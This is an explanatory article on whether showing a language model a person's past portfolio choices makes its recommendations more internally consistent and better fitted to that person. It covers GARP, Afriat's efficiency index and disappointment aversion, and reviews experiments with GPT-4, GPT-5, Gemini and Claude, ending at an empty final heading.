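# Does showing a language model someone's past choices make its recommendations more consistent and more personal?

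## What consistency and personalisation mean for a recommendation

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting how a passage continues. People increasingly ask these models for advice on which flight to book, how to divide savings between two funds, or whether an insurance policy is worth its premium. The right answer often depends on who is asking. For example, a parent with a small child may pay a good deal to avoid a change of planes, while a student may pay nothing. One way to tell the model about the person is to put a choice record, a list of their earlier decisions, in the prompt (the text the model receives) before the new question. People hope this record will make the advice more consistent and more personal.

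"Consistent" can mean three things here. Internal consistency means that a whole set of recommendations could come from maximising one utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Repeat consistency means that the same request gets the same recommendation each time. This is not automatic for language models, because they usually pick their words with some randomness. Fit to the person, the aim of personalisation, is how close a recommendation comes to what that person would choose or prefer.

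An adviser can have perfect internal and repeat consistency and no fit at all. For example, an adviser that always recommends the investment with the highest average return maximises a single function and never varies, but it gives the same advice to a gambler and to a pensioner who cannot afford a loss. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to advise a customer without giving it any information about them, and its recommendations implied this rule. A model's default preferences are those its advice implies when the prompt gives no information about the user.

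### Learning from a record

A model's behaviour depends on its prompt and its weights, the very large set of numbers that training fixes. In-context learning means adapting to information in the prompt without changing the weights. For example, Kim and colleagues' prompt tells the model to act as a recommendation system and find what the customer "likes most". It then gives a table of the prices the customer faced and the amounts they bought in earlier rounds, followed by 25 new rounds that need a recommendation. The prompt doesn't name a theory of preferences or describe the customer's character, so the model learns about the customer only from the table. The researchers start every request afresh, so nothing the model learns about the customer carries over to the next one.

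Tastes such as a dislike of risk have to be inferred from a table of purchases. A preference inferred from what someone chose is called a revealed preference. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that a person who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals that they prefer the one they bought. A stated preference is one the person reports in words or on a questionnaire, which is how automated investment services usually learn about their clients. Inferring preferences from purchases assumes that people choose what they like best, but people sometimes make mistakes, and sometimes their behaviour differs from what they say they want.

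### The two-asset budget task

Much of the evidence on choice records comes from one laboratory task. A person divides a fixed budget, say 100, between two assets, A and B. Chance then picks one of the two with equal probability, and that asset pays one unit per share while the other pays nothing. If the prices per share are p_A and p_B, the person chooses numbers of shares x_A and x_B such that p_A·x_A + p_B·x_B = 100. Buying equal numbers of shares removes the risk. Moving money from there into the cheaper asset raises the average payoff but opens a gap between the good outcome and the bad one. The prices change from round to round, so each round presents a new trade-off between safety and return.

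Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, ran the task with 93 students and staff at Berkeley. Each made 50 choices and was paid for one round drawn at random. Most people's choices were close to internally consistent, but they differed greatly from one person to the next. One subject nearly always bought equal amounts of the two assets, and another spent nearly equal sums on them. Many chose safe portfolios at some prices and riskier ones at others. Putting everything into the cheaper asset in every round, as GPT-5 advises by default, is perfectly consistent, but none of the 47 subjects for whom the two states were equally likely did so.

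Kim and colleagues have since given the task to language models. In their first experiment, they used GPT-4 and gave it 25 choices from each of 1,182 people.

### GARP, Afriat's theorem and the CCEI

Suppose a person has a budget of 100 in each of two rounds. In the first, asset A costs 1 and asset B costs 2, and the person buys 20 of A and 40 of B, written (20, 40). In the second, A costs 2 and B costs 1, and the person buys (40, 20). Each time the person spends the full 100, although the bundle bought in the other round would have cost only 40 + 2×20 = 80. The first choice therefore reveals a strict preference for (20, 40) over (40, 20), and the second reveals the opposite. No utility function that rises with the payoffs can produce both choices.

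The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this to chains of any length. Bundle x is revealed preferred to y if the person bought x when y cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less. GARP forbids any chain in which x¹ is revealed preferred to x², x² to x³ and so on, up to a last bundle that is strictly revealed preferred to x¹. Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function obeys GARP, because a violation would require the utility of x¹ to be greater than itself. With only two assets, the check is simpler because every violating chain contains two rounds that contradict each other.

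The economist Sydney Afriat proved the surprising half in 1967. If a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function accounts for every one of them. GARP is thus the only thing that utility maximisation requires of such data. The proof turns on finding, for each round t, a number u_t (the utility of the bundle bought) and a positive number λ_t (the value of a little extra budget) such that, for every pair of rounds s and t,

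u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at round t's prices − amount spent in round t).

Given such numbers, we can write down the utility function directly. In the example, the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 20λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and nearly everybody fails it somewhere over many rounds, so researchers also measure how badly people fail. The usual measure is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI. It uses a number e between 0 and 1, and counts x as revealed preferred to y only if y cost no more than e times what the person spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, starting with those where y cost nearly as much as the person spent, until no contradiction is left. The CCEI is the largest e at which GARP holds (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, both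 comparisons rest on a bundle that cost 80 out of 100. They still contradict each other at e = 0.81. At e = 0.8 neither comparison is strict any longer and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8. A CCEI of 1 means full consistency, except in some cases involving exact ties.

### Consistent choices that make no sense

Suppose a customer puts the whole budget into asset A in every round, whatever the prices. These choices satisfy GARP and have a CCEI of 1, because a utility function that cares almost only about A explains them all. In a round where A costs 2 and B costs 1, the customer gets 50 shares of A, which give an even chance of 50 or nothing. The same money would have bought 100 shares of B, which give an even chance of 100 or nothing. Someone who cares only about the payoffs has no reason to take the smaller prize at the same odds, however cautious or reckless they are.

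This is a dominated choice, meaning that it is worse than an available alternative whatever the person's attitude to risk. The technical name is a violation of first-order stochastic dominance. When the states are equally likely, dominated choices are easy to recognise because the person buys more of the pricier asset. Swapping the two amounts would give the same odds and payoffs for less money, and the saving could buy more of both assets. The person who bought (20, 40) at prices of 1 and 2 also made this mistake, though a single round cannot violate GARP.

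A stricter test catches such choices by admitting only utility functions that treat the two equally likely states alike. On this test, the score of the customer who always buys A falls from 1 to 0.5 if the prices are (1, 2) and (2, 1), because at the second prices the same amount of B costs half as much. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, measured both scores for 168 students who each made 50 choices among three assets. On the ordinary CCEI, 16.1 percent were perfectly consistent and 63.1 percent scored above 0.95. On the stricter score, nobody was perfect and only 28.0 percent scored above 0.95. So a good part of the behaviour that looks orderly on the ordinary score includes choices that are hard to defend on any view of risk.

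If an adviser with such a record in its prompt copies the habit, its advice matches what the customer does but leaves the customer with worse gambles than the money could buy. Correcting the habit may serve the customer better, but the advice then departs from the record. Similarly, an adviser that reproduced the contradictory purchases of (20, 40) and (40, 20) would predict the person perfectly but have the same CCEI of 0.8. A closer fit to the record can therefore lower internal consistency, which need not mean the model has reasoned any worse.

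Internal consistency also does not show what the adviser is maximising. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes GARP-style penalties for testing and training language models because they can be computed from the model's answers alone, with no outside judgement of which answers are good. Andrews stresses that the penalties therefore cannot replace other evaluation, since a model could pass every consistency test and still pursue a terrible objective.

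### Describing a person with two numbers

To measure fit, researchers need a description of the person that is precise enough to say what they would buy at new prices. The usual choice is the disappointment aversion model of the economist Faruk Gul. It values a portfolio as

U = w·u(better payoff) + (1 − w)·u(worse payoff), with w = 1/(2 + β),

where u(z) = (z^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ), or the logarithm of z when ρ = 1.

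Risk aversion, ρ, is the curvature of u. At ρ = 0, every extra unit of payoff is worth as much as the last, so the person chooses the highest average payoff. As ρ rises, extra payoff matters less to someone who already has plenty, and the person gives up more average payoff to even out the two states. Economists call this form of u constant relative risk aversion, because a person's attitude to gambling a given share of their payoff is the same however large the payoff is.

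Disappointment aversion, β, changes the weights on the two outcomes. At β = 0 both outcomes get a weight of one half, matching their probabilities, and the model reduces to expected utility. A positive β puts extra weight on the worse outcome. For example, at β = 0.5 the weights are 0.4 for the better outcome and 0.6 for the worse. A negative β, which must stay above −1, puts extra weight on the better outcome. When β is positive, the person buys equal amounts of both assets, and so takes no risk, unless the more expensive asset costs more than 1 + β times as much as the cheaper one. Choi and colleagues found that choices clustered at this safe portfolio, and that over half of their subjects had a significant degree of loss or disappointment aversion. The median estimates were 0.179 for β and 0.438 for ρ.

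The table gives the purchases that the formula implies for five people with a budget of 100.

| β | ρ | Buys at prices (1, 2) | Buys at prices (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 66.7 of A, 16.7 of B | 80 of A, 5 of B |
| −0.5 | 1 | 66.7 of A, 16.7 of B | 66.7 of A, 8.3 of B |
| 0 | 1 | 50 of A, 25 of B | 50 of A, 12.5 of B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 of A, 30 of B | 40 of A, 15 of B |
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 of A, 33.3 of B | 33.3 of A, 16.7 of B |

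All five have a CCEI of 1, so the index can't distinguish them, yet advice that suits one would be wrong for another. The top two rows also show why a short record may not be enough. At prices of 1 and 2, a mildly risk-averse person and a more risk-averse person who overweights the good outcome buy exactly the same thing. Even a very capable model couldn't identify which of the two it was advising from that choice alone. It would need data from a round with different prices.

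### The limits of the CCEI

Researchers often read the CCEI as a measure of wasted money, so that a score of 0.8 means the person wasted 20 percent of the budget. Dembo and colleagues describe it in a similar way, but say "as much as". Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that money is wasted only if the person could have reached the same goal for less. If the choices contradict each other, no utility function fits them, so it is unclear what the goal was. Treating the purchased bundles themselves as the goal doesn't solve the problem. In one of Echenique's examples the CCEI is 0.8, but the person would have saved 35 percent by buying each of the two bundles at the other's prices.

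Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index with more careful wording. A CCEI of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, materially no more than 20 percent of the person's spending in any round was beyond what they needed to reach the utility they got in that round. It also means that no utility function brings this share below 20 percent in every round. The earlier example fits this definition. Suppose the person values a portfolio by the product of its two payoffs. Then (20, 40) and (40, 20) are equally good, and in each round the person could have had the other one for 80. Echenique accepts this wording as correct and asks applied researchers to adopt it. The remaining disagreement is about what the index is useful for.

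On that point Echenique has a stronger case, because the CCEI reflects how severe the contradictions are, not how often they occur. He describes two shoppers who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both get a CCEI of 0.8. In another of his examples, the shopper with the less stable tastes gets the higher score. Small differences in CCEI between sets of recommendations therefore deserve little weight unless the researchers also count the contradictions.

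A high score also means little if the test was easy. Choices from two budget lines that never cross cannot produce a violation, and neither can a single choice. According to Dembo and colleagues, the test's power depends on how often the budgets intersect and how many decisions there are. The standard check is to simulate someone who chooses at random. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, did this for 25 two-good budgets and found that 99.9 percent of random choosers violated GARP, so passing that test is meaningful. Two-good budgets are much worse at distinguishing one theory of risk from another. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but avoided dominated choices. With two assets, more than 80 percent of them scored above 0.9 for consistency with expected utility, compared with just over 20 percent with three.

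Exact ties cause a smaller problem, which Andrews points out. If the person in the worked example buys 33⅓ of each asset in the second round, that bundle costs exactly 100 at the first round's prices. The first-round bundle, (20, 40), costs 80 at the second round's prices, so GARP fails. But the slightest reduction in e removes the tied comparison, so the CCEI is still 1. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties almost impossible, provided the choices use up the whole budget.

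The experiment by Chen and colleagues also shows that a model can score near-perfectly on consistency with little personalisation. They told GPT-3.5, a 2023 model several generations behind today's, to act as a human decision maker and ran it through the 25 budgets 100 times. For risky assets, its average CCEI was 0.998, against 0.980 for people doing the same task. Its estimated preferences varied far less than people's. When the prompt described the decision maker as female, elderly, a young child or college-educated, neither the score nor the estimated preferences changed appreciably, although both differ between such groups of people.

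The consistency score changed with the wording of the prices. When the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and left the budgets unchanged, the average score fell to 0.901 and about a third of the runs scored below 0.9. People's scores also fell, but by less. Andrews suggests giving a model the same problem in several wordings and counting any contradiction between its answers as a violation, so that the consistency score also reflects sensitivity to wording.

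## GPT-4 given 25 choices from each of 1,182 people

The first version of Kim and colleagues' study, from January 2024, examined how a record of someone's past choices affects a model's advice. They used GPT-4 and repeated the tests with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's schedule for retiring its models, lists October 23, 2026 as their shutdown date. The study's 2026 redesign uses newer models, but they advise simulated investors. The older experiment still matters because its records came from real people, who make mistakes and contradict themselves.

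Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, collected these records through an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each of 1,182 adults made 25 choices in the two-asset task by clicking a point on a budget line, and was paid for one round at a quarter of a euro per point. Their average CCEI was 0.881, compared with 0.954 for the Berkeley students and staff, even though the Berkeley test was stricter because it had 50 rounds. The researchers suggest that people are inconsistent because they miscalculate, click in the wrong place, or fall back on simple rules when a problem is hard, and that their tastes may also shift between rounds for reasons the experimenter can't see.

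### The three prompts

In one prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a human decision maker and pick the investments it liked most. They gave it the 25 rounds one at a time, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. Its average CCEI across 300 runs was 0.998.

In another prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4 to act as a recommendation system, with no information about the customer. It received a table of the returns on both assets in all 25 rounds and gave all its recommendations in a single answer. The researchers ran this prompt 100 times.

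The remaining prompt was the same but added the customer's choices from 25 earlier rounds. GPT-4 answered it once for each of the 1,182 people.

Comparing the two recommendation prompts best isolates the effect of the record. Both give the model the same role, 25 rounds and way of answering, so any difference between their results must come from the record or from chance. The human-decision prompt changes both the role and the format. The table below gives the averages for the two kinds of recommendation and for the people's own choices.

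| Average | GPT-4 without data | GPT-4 with a choice record | The people themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.881 |
| Deviation from expected utility | 0.144 | 0.849 | 3.006 |
| Disappointment aversion (β) | −0.045 | 0.038 | 0.277 |
| Risk aversion (ρ) | 0.645 | 0.605 | 3.259 |

The deviation from expected utility is roughly how much the prices would have to change for a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser to have made all the choices. A score of 0 means that no change is needed.

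Showing GPT-4 a person's choices moved its average CCEI, deviation index and β about a quarter of the way from their defaults to the people's averages. The shift in β suggests some personalisation, because the people were disappointment averse on average, whereas GPT-4's default advice slightly overweighted the better outcome. The shift in the CCEI means only that the advice became less consistent, like the people's own choices.

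The people's scores are also not strictly comparable with GPT-4's, because some sets of budgets make contradictions easier than others. Each person faced a separate random draw of budgets, while GPT-4 gave advice on the same 25 rounds every time. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without a record doesn't have this problem.

The average ρ of 3.259 is misleading because very high estimates can pull it far above the typical value. The median person had a ρ of 0.615, close to GPT-4's default, but one person in twenty had an estimate above 23. Estimates that high come from people who buy nearly equal amounts of both assets whatever the prices, and in that range even large differences in ρ barely change what people buy. With a budget of 100 and prices of 1 and 2, someone with β = 0 and ρ = 10 buys 34.9 of A and 32.6 of B, while someone with ρ = 23 buys 34.0 and 33.0.

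### Where the lost consistency came from

When GPT-4 had a customer's past choices, the 25th percentile of CCEI was still 1, so at least three quarters of customers got fully consistent advice. The fall in the average to 0.970 came from at most a quarter of customers, whose advice must have averaged about 0.88 or less. The 5th percentile was 0.778, compared with 0.999 without the past choices.

A natural explanation is that GPT-4 repeated contradictions from the records in its advice. Kim and colleagues' second experiment supports this. They took 100 of the people with moderate preferences, meaning that both β and ρ fell in the middle half of the sample. From each person's estimated β and ρ, they calculated what someone with those preferences would buy at randomly drawn returns. These records had no mistakes and a CCEI of 1. The researchers gave GPT-4 between 1 and 175 of these choices, and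 its recommendations had an average CCEI of 1.000 however many it was given.

The two experiments also differed in ways other than noise. The simulated customers all had moderate preferences, while the real records included people who put everything into one asset or always played it safe. The simulated customers also followed the disappointment aversion formula exactly, so they never made a dominated choice. The procedure may have differed too. Kim and colleagues describe the simulated customers' recommendations as independent of one another, whereas GPT-4 gave all 25 recommendations for a real person in one reply. But separate answers should make contradictions more likely, so this difference probably doesn't explain why the advice to simulated customers was so consistent.

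Moderate preferences do not seem to explain it either. The real choices of people in the moderate group had an average CCEI of 0.833, lower than the full sample's 0.881. Extreme preferences can be perfectly consistent, as when someone always buys equal amounts. The moderate people's choices were, if anything, noisier, and simulating them removed the noise. Comparing the advice GPT-4 gave the same 100 people from their real choices and from their simulated ones would settle the question.

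Another possibility is that these models become less consistent whenever a prompt departs from the simplest form, whatever the record contains. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list of 11 possible portfolios instead of asking it to divide the budget freely, its average CCEI for risky assets fell from 0.998 to 0.843, and about half the runs scored below 0.9. People's scores also fell, but by less. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 falls back on familiar patterns, such as choosing the first or last option, when the format is unfamiliar. Making its word choice more random barely changed the scores, although nearly a tenth of its responses were invalid at the highest setting.

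Later work found similar fragility in other models. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its choices much less likely to satisfy GARP. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models respond coherently to the economic content of a choice but are also swayed by irrelevant features. The models' attitudes to risk also differed enough to produce different portfolios. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models a 25-round version of the test, and two were more consistent than Llama and Qwen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of decision.

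This fragility alone doesn't account for GPT-4's lower score with real records. The simulated records changed the prompt in the same way, by adding a passage about the customer and a table of past choices, yet the advice stayed consistent, even at 175 choices, when the table was seven times as long as a real person's. The table's contents seem to matter, and noise is the most likely cause of the lower score.

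GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern more strongly. Its average CCEI fell from 0.989 without data to 0.902 with real records, and one set of recommendations in twenty scored 0.341 or lower. With simulated records, its average stayed between 0.972 and 0.989. The lowest of these averages came with records of 25 choices, the same length as the real ones, so even a clean record may have reduced GPT-3.5's consistency slightly, though much less than the real records did.

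The evidence would be even stronger if the customers whose own choices were least consistent had also received the least consistent advice. Averages can't show whether they did, because the contradictory advice could have gone to people whose choices were consistent.

### How closely the advice followed each customer

Matching a group's average also doesn't show that advice is personalised, because an adviser that gave everyone the same advice, suited to the average person, would match it. Among the 322 people with moderate preferences, the average ρ was 0.606, and Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the average ρ in GPT-4's personalised advice. They take this as a sign that GPT-4 can learn the preferences of moderate people, but its default ρ, with no data, was already 0.645.

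To measure fit, one has to compare each customer with the advice that customer received. Kim and colleagues estimated β and ρ from each set of recommendations, as if the adviser were a person making those choices. They then fitted a straight line across the 100 simulated customers:

ρ in the advice = constant + slope × customer's own ρ

If GPT-4 fully tracked its customers' risk aversion, the slope would be 1 and the constant 0. A slope of 0 would mean that its advice didn't vary with risk aversion at all. The same kind of line was fitted for β. The table gives the slopes for GPT-4 on both ρ and β, and for GPT-3.5 on ρ only.

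| Choices in the record | ρ slope, GPT-4 | β slope, GPT-4 | ρ slope, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.608 |
| 25 | 0.375 | 0.069 | 0.524 |
| 75 | 0.418 | 0.044 | 0.579 |
| 175 | 0.468 | 0.122 | 0.486 |

GPT-4 learned nothing about risk aversion from a single choice, which is unsurprising because one purchase fits many combinations of β and ρ. Most of the improvement came with the first ten choices. Going from 10 choices to 175 raised the slope by only another 0.143, and each slope has a standard error of about 0.06. Even with 175 choices, the advice given to two customers differed by less than half as much as the customers themselves did.

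The line for 175 choices has a constant of 0.458 and a slope of 0.468. A bold customer with a ρ of 0.4 therefore gets advice with a ρ of 0.458 + 0.468 × 0.4 = 0.645, and a cautious customer with a ρ of 0.9 gets 0.879. A difference of 0.5 between the customers' ρ values produces a difference of only 0.234 in their advice.

The advice suits the bold customer less well than the cautious one. At prices of 1 and 2, with β at zero, the bold customer would buy 73.9 of A and 13.1 of B, but the advice is to buy 59.4 and 20.3, a much safer portfolio. The cautious customer would buy 51.9 and 24.0, and the advice is nearly the same, at 52.4 and 23.8. The advice pulls both towards a ρ of about 0.86, well above the moderate group's average of about 0.6. For most of these customers, the ρ in the advice was higher than their own.

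This doesn't necessarily mean that most of them got advice that was too safe, because GPT-4 also got β wrong, in the opposite direction. A customer with the moderate group's average preferences (β of 0.101 and ρ of 0.606) buys 57.2 of A and 21.4 of B at prices of 1 and 2. GPT-4's average advice after 175 choices had a β of −0.034 and a ρ of 0.734, which implies buying 57.4 and 21.3, so the two errors almost cancel. They cancel less well at prices of 1 and 4, where the customer would buy 67.8 of A and the advice implies 63.4. Regressions that take one parameter at a time can make advice look worse than it is. Comparing the recommended purchases directly with what the customer would buy avoids this problem.

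GPT-4 learned very little about disappointment aversion however many choices it had. The slope for β never rose above 0.122, and none of the slopes for longer records differed significantly from the one for a single choice. Part of the difficulty is that the clearest evidence of β comes from only a few rounds. A customer with a β of 0.1 buys equal amounts of both assets only when the more expensive one costs at most 10 percent more, which happens in about one round in nine at the returns the researchers drew. A record of 10 choices would contain about one such round. But a record of 175 would contain about 19, so GPT-4 had the information by then and didn't use it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answers, it mentioned consistency, risk and expected return but nothing resembling disappointment.

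The slopes for real records were lower. Among people with moderate preferences, the slope for ρ was 0.185, about half the 0.375 that GPT-4 reached with 25 simulated choices. Noise in real people's choices could lower the slope by making their preferences harder for GPT-4 to infer. It could also lower the slope even if the advice is good, because the researchers had to estimate each person's ρ from the same 25 noisy choices, and errors in those estimates flatten the line. This second problem doesn't arise with simulated customers, because the researchers know their true ρ. So 0.185 probably understates how well GPT-4 tracked real people's preferences, though these figures alone aren't enough to tell by how much.

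The slope for all 1,182 people was 0.003, but this understates how well GPT-4 personalised its advice. The people with a ρ above 20 dominate the fitted line, so the slope could be high only if the advice they received had similarly huge values, even though a ρ of 10 would lead to almost the same purchases. GPT-4 did serve cautious people badly, however. A quarter of the people had a ρ above 0.947, while 95 percent of the personalised recommendations had a ρ of 0.844 or less. A customer who never takes a risk needs recommendations to buy equal amounts every time, and by this measure GPT-4 rarely came close.

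Kim and colleagues judge GPT-4 better and more stable than GPT-3.5 at personalisation. The figures support "more stable", because with 10 or more choices the standard errors for GPT-3.5's ρ slopes are roughly one and a half to three times as large as GPT-4's. They don't clearly support "better", because GPT-3.5's ρ slopes from 10 choices upwards were all higher than GPT-4's, including 0.287 against 0.185 with real records from moderate people. Most of these gaps are within the margin of error. GPT-3.5's advice was much less consistent, but it seems to have followed its customers' risk aversion at least as closely, which suggests that consistency and fit are different things.

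Kim and colleagues used a plain prompt, and they suggest that telling the model which preferences to look for might have improved the results.

### The customer who kept overpaying

One Dutch participant bought more of the more expensive asset in 8 of the 25 rounds. Because the two states were equally likely, each of these choices was dominated. Given this person's record, GPT-4 recommended dominated portfolios in 4 of its own 25 rounds.

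In one of them, each point invested in A would return about 42 cents and each point in B about 70 cents. GPT-4 recommended putting 78 of the 100 points into A, which gave the customer an even chance of about $33 or $15. Investing 36 points in A and 47 in B would have given the same odds of the same amounts, with 16 points left over to invest.

Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 doesn't try to correct its customers. It seems to treat a person's past choices as a guide to what they want and to recommend more of the same. But one customer, whom the researchers picked as an illustration, is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the case doesn't show how often GPT-4 copied dominated choices. Such choices were common in the Dutch sample, though. When Choi and colleagues scored it on a stricter version of the CCEI that penalises dominated choices, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

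Recommendations that copy these choices may well predict what the customer would do, but it is less clear that they are good advice. The prompt asked for the solutions the customer "likes most", and a person who repeatedly buys more of A when A costs more has given some evidence of liking A. But A and B were only labels for two equally likely payoffs in this task, so it is hard to see what the customer could have gained by paying more for A. With a real investment, there might be a good reason for the habit, such as a wish to support a particular company.

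Choi and colleagues found that households were wealthier when the person in charge of the finances chose more consistently in the task. Among households with similar incomes and education, a CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. This correlation fits the idea that low scores partly reflect difficulty with decisions and not just unusual tastes. If so, an adviser that reproduces a person's inconsistency is not helping them much.

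Evidence from asking people directly is more mixed. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule the person had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many people revised the choice to fit the rule. Advice that copied their original choices would have repeated what they regarded as mistakes.

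*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modified this procedure out of concern that it was biased, and got a different result. About a quarter of participants broke a rule in a clearly interpretable way, and nearly 70 percent of these violations were intentional. This weakens the case for correcting every choice that breaks a rule. But the 70 percent figure covers several rules, including some that thoughtful people reject, so it doesn't show that anyone deliberately pays more for the same gamble.

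A table of purchases doesn't show whether a violation was intentional or a slip. An adviser could find out by telling the overpaying customer that the same gamble was available for 16 points less and letting the customer choose, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their participants. GPT-4 couldn't do this in the experiment because it was prompted only for investments and couldn't converse with the customer.

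## GPT-5, Gemini and Claude advising simulated investors

The Dutch records don't show what each person wanted or which purchases were mistakes. In the April 2026 version of their study, Kim and colleagues avoid both problems by inventing all the customers. In the first version, they tested whether GPT-4's advice was rational and whether it resembled people's own choices. Now they test whether a model can work out preferences that they fixed beforehand. The advisers are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025 and since replaced by their makers.

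### Simulate, recommend, evaluate

The researchers call their procedure Simulate-Recommend-Evaluate. They simulate customers with the disappointment aversion formula, as in the second GPT-4 experiment, but choose the preferences themselves. They use 11 values of β, from −0.9 to 0.9, and four values of ρ (0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95), which makes 44 types of customer.

The model then receives 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of these choices, along with 25 new pairs of prices, and recommends a purchase for each pair in a single reply. The new prices are the same for every customer, and the researchers collect 30 replies to each request. They compare each recommendation with the purchase the customer's formula gives at those prices.

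Take the customer they treat as typical, with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.45, and suppose that A costs 2 and B costs 5. When it is worth taking some risk, the formula implies

x_A / x_B = (p_B / ((1 + β) × p_A))^(1/ρ).

Dividing the price ratio of 2.5 by 1.1 gives 2.27. Raising that to the power 1/0.45 gives 6.2, so the customer wants 6.2 times as much of A as of B. With a budget of 100, the customer buys 35.6 of A and 5.7 of B. A customer with the same ρ and budget but a β of 0.9 wants only 1.84 times as much of A as of B, and buys 21.2 of A and 11.5 of B.

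If an adviser gets ρ right but assumes a β of 0.1 for the customer whose β is 0.9, the customer ends up with 35.6 and 5.7. The customer likes this only as much as the best portfolio they could have bought with 92.3, so the mistake wastes 7.7 percent of the budget. For the typical customer, an adviser who ignored β altogether would recommend 37.7 and 4.9, which wastes only 0.2 percent.

The main measure of error is the straight-line distance between the recommended purchase and the best one, as a percentage of the size of the best one. In the example of the mistaken β, this error is 64 percent, although the customer wastes only 7.7 percent of the budget. Two other measures are the difference between the recommended and best shares for the cheaper asset, and the utility the customer loses by following the advice.

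To find out what the model learned about each preference, they fit the formula to the 25 recommendations and compare the estimates with the true values:

error in ρ = |estimated ρ − true ρ| / |true ρ|

error in β = |estimated β − true β| / |true β|, or simply |estimated β| when the true β is 0.

Percentage errors in β can be misleading when β is small. An adviser that always behaves as if β were 0 has a 100 percent error both for a customer whose β is 0.1 and for one whose β is 0.9. But at prices of 2 and 5, it wastes 0.2 percent of the first customer's budget and about 10 percent of the second's.

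### What longer records added

After seeing five choices by the typical customer, GPT-5 made recommendations that were on average less than 5 percent away from the best purchases. That is about the difference between buying 34.0 and 6.4 and buying 35.6 and 5.7. The recommendations were no closer after 125 choices. Between 1 choice and 125, the estimates of ρ approached the true value of 0.45, but the estimates of β stayed near 0. GPT-4's advice had similarly barely followed its customers' β.

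To compare all 44 types of customer, the researchers divide the error after 125 choices by the error after five. A ratio below 1 means the extra choices helped. GPT-5's ratio for distance was close to 1 for most types, and Kim and colleagues conclude that its ability to learn preferences from choices is otherwise limited.

That conclusion is too strong, because a ratio near 1 can also mean that the advice was already good after five choices, as it was for the typical customer. The ratio also leaves out any improvement from those first five choices. With no record, GPT-5 puts the whole budget into the cheaper asset. At prices of 2 and 5, this would waste 24 percent of the typical customer's budget, while advice that is off by 5 percent wastes about 0.1 percent. Most of the benefit this customer could get from a record therefore came from the first five choices.

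A ratio above 1 does indicate a weakness. For customers with a positive β, GPT-5's errors in utility and in the share of the cheaper asset were consistently larger with 125 past choices than with five. Many of the real people in the Dutch and Berkeley samples belong to this group. Longer records helped most clearly at a β of −0.9, which describes someone who cares almost only about the better outcome.

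GPT-5 also learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. With longer records, its error in ρ fell substantially for customers with a ρ of 0.7 or 0.95, though it often rose for those with a ρ of 0.2. Its error in β did not fall much for most customers, except those with a β of 0.9.

Gemini's advice got worse with more data for most types of customer. It improved consistently only when β was 0.9 or, for some of the less risk-averse customers, 0.5. Gemini's estimates of ρ improved least when β was near 0.

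Claude improved across most of the grid, on every measure and for both β and ρ. This is good evidence that a language model can infer disappointment aversion from a table of purchases, and that not all such models share GPT-5's difficulty with it. Claude may not have given the best advice of the three after 125 choices, though, because a model that starts with larger errors has more room to improve.

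The confidence intervals in the study cover only the randomness in the models' replies. Each type of customer had one fixed record, so the results for one or five choices also depend on which prices happened to come up. Repeating the experiment with several records for each type would show how much the results vary with those prices.

Experiments with real people also suggest that the first few choices carry most of the useful information. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of these later choices from the earlier ones and 71 percent from the written instructions. Two earlier choices predicted as well as the instructions, so the other eleven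 added about three percentage points. GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

Some of that accuracy took little skill, since guessing gets half of such choices right and some of the pairs had an obviously better lottery. The hardest people to predict were those who often broke expected utility theory in ways that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. For example, someone may prefer a sure sum to a good chance of a larger prize, but switch to the larger prize when both probabilities shrink in proportion. Gul designed disappointment aversion partly to explain such choices, so this result fits with GPT-5's trouble learning β.

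### The records held enough information

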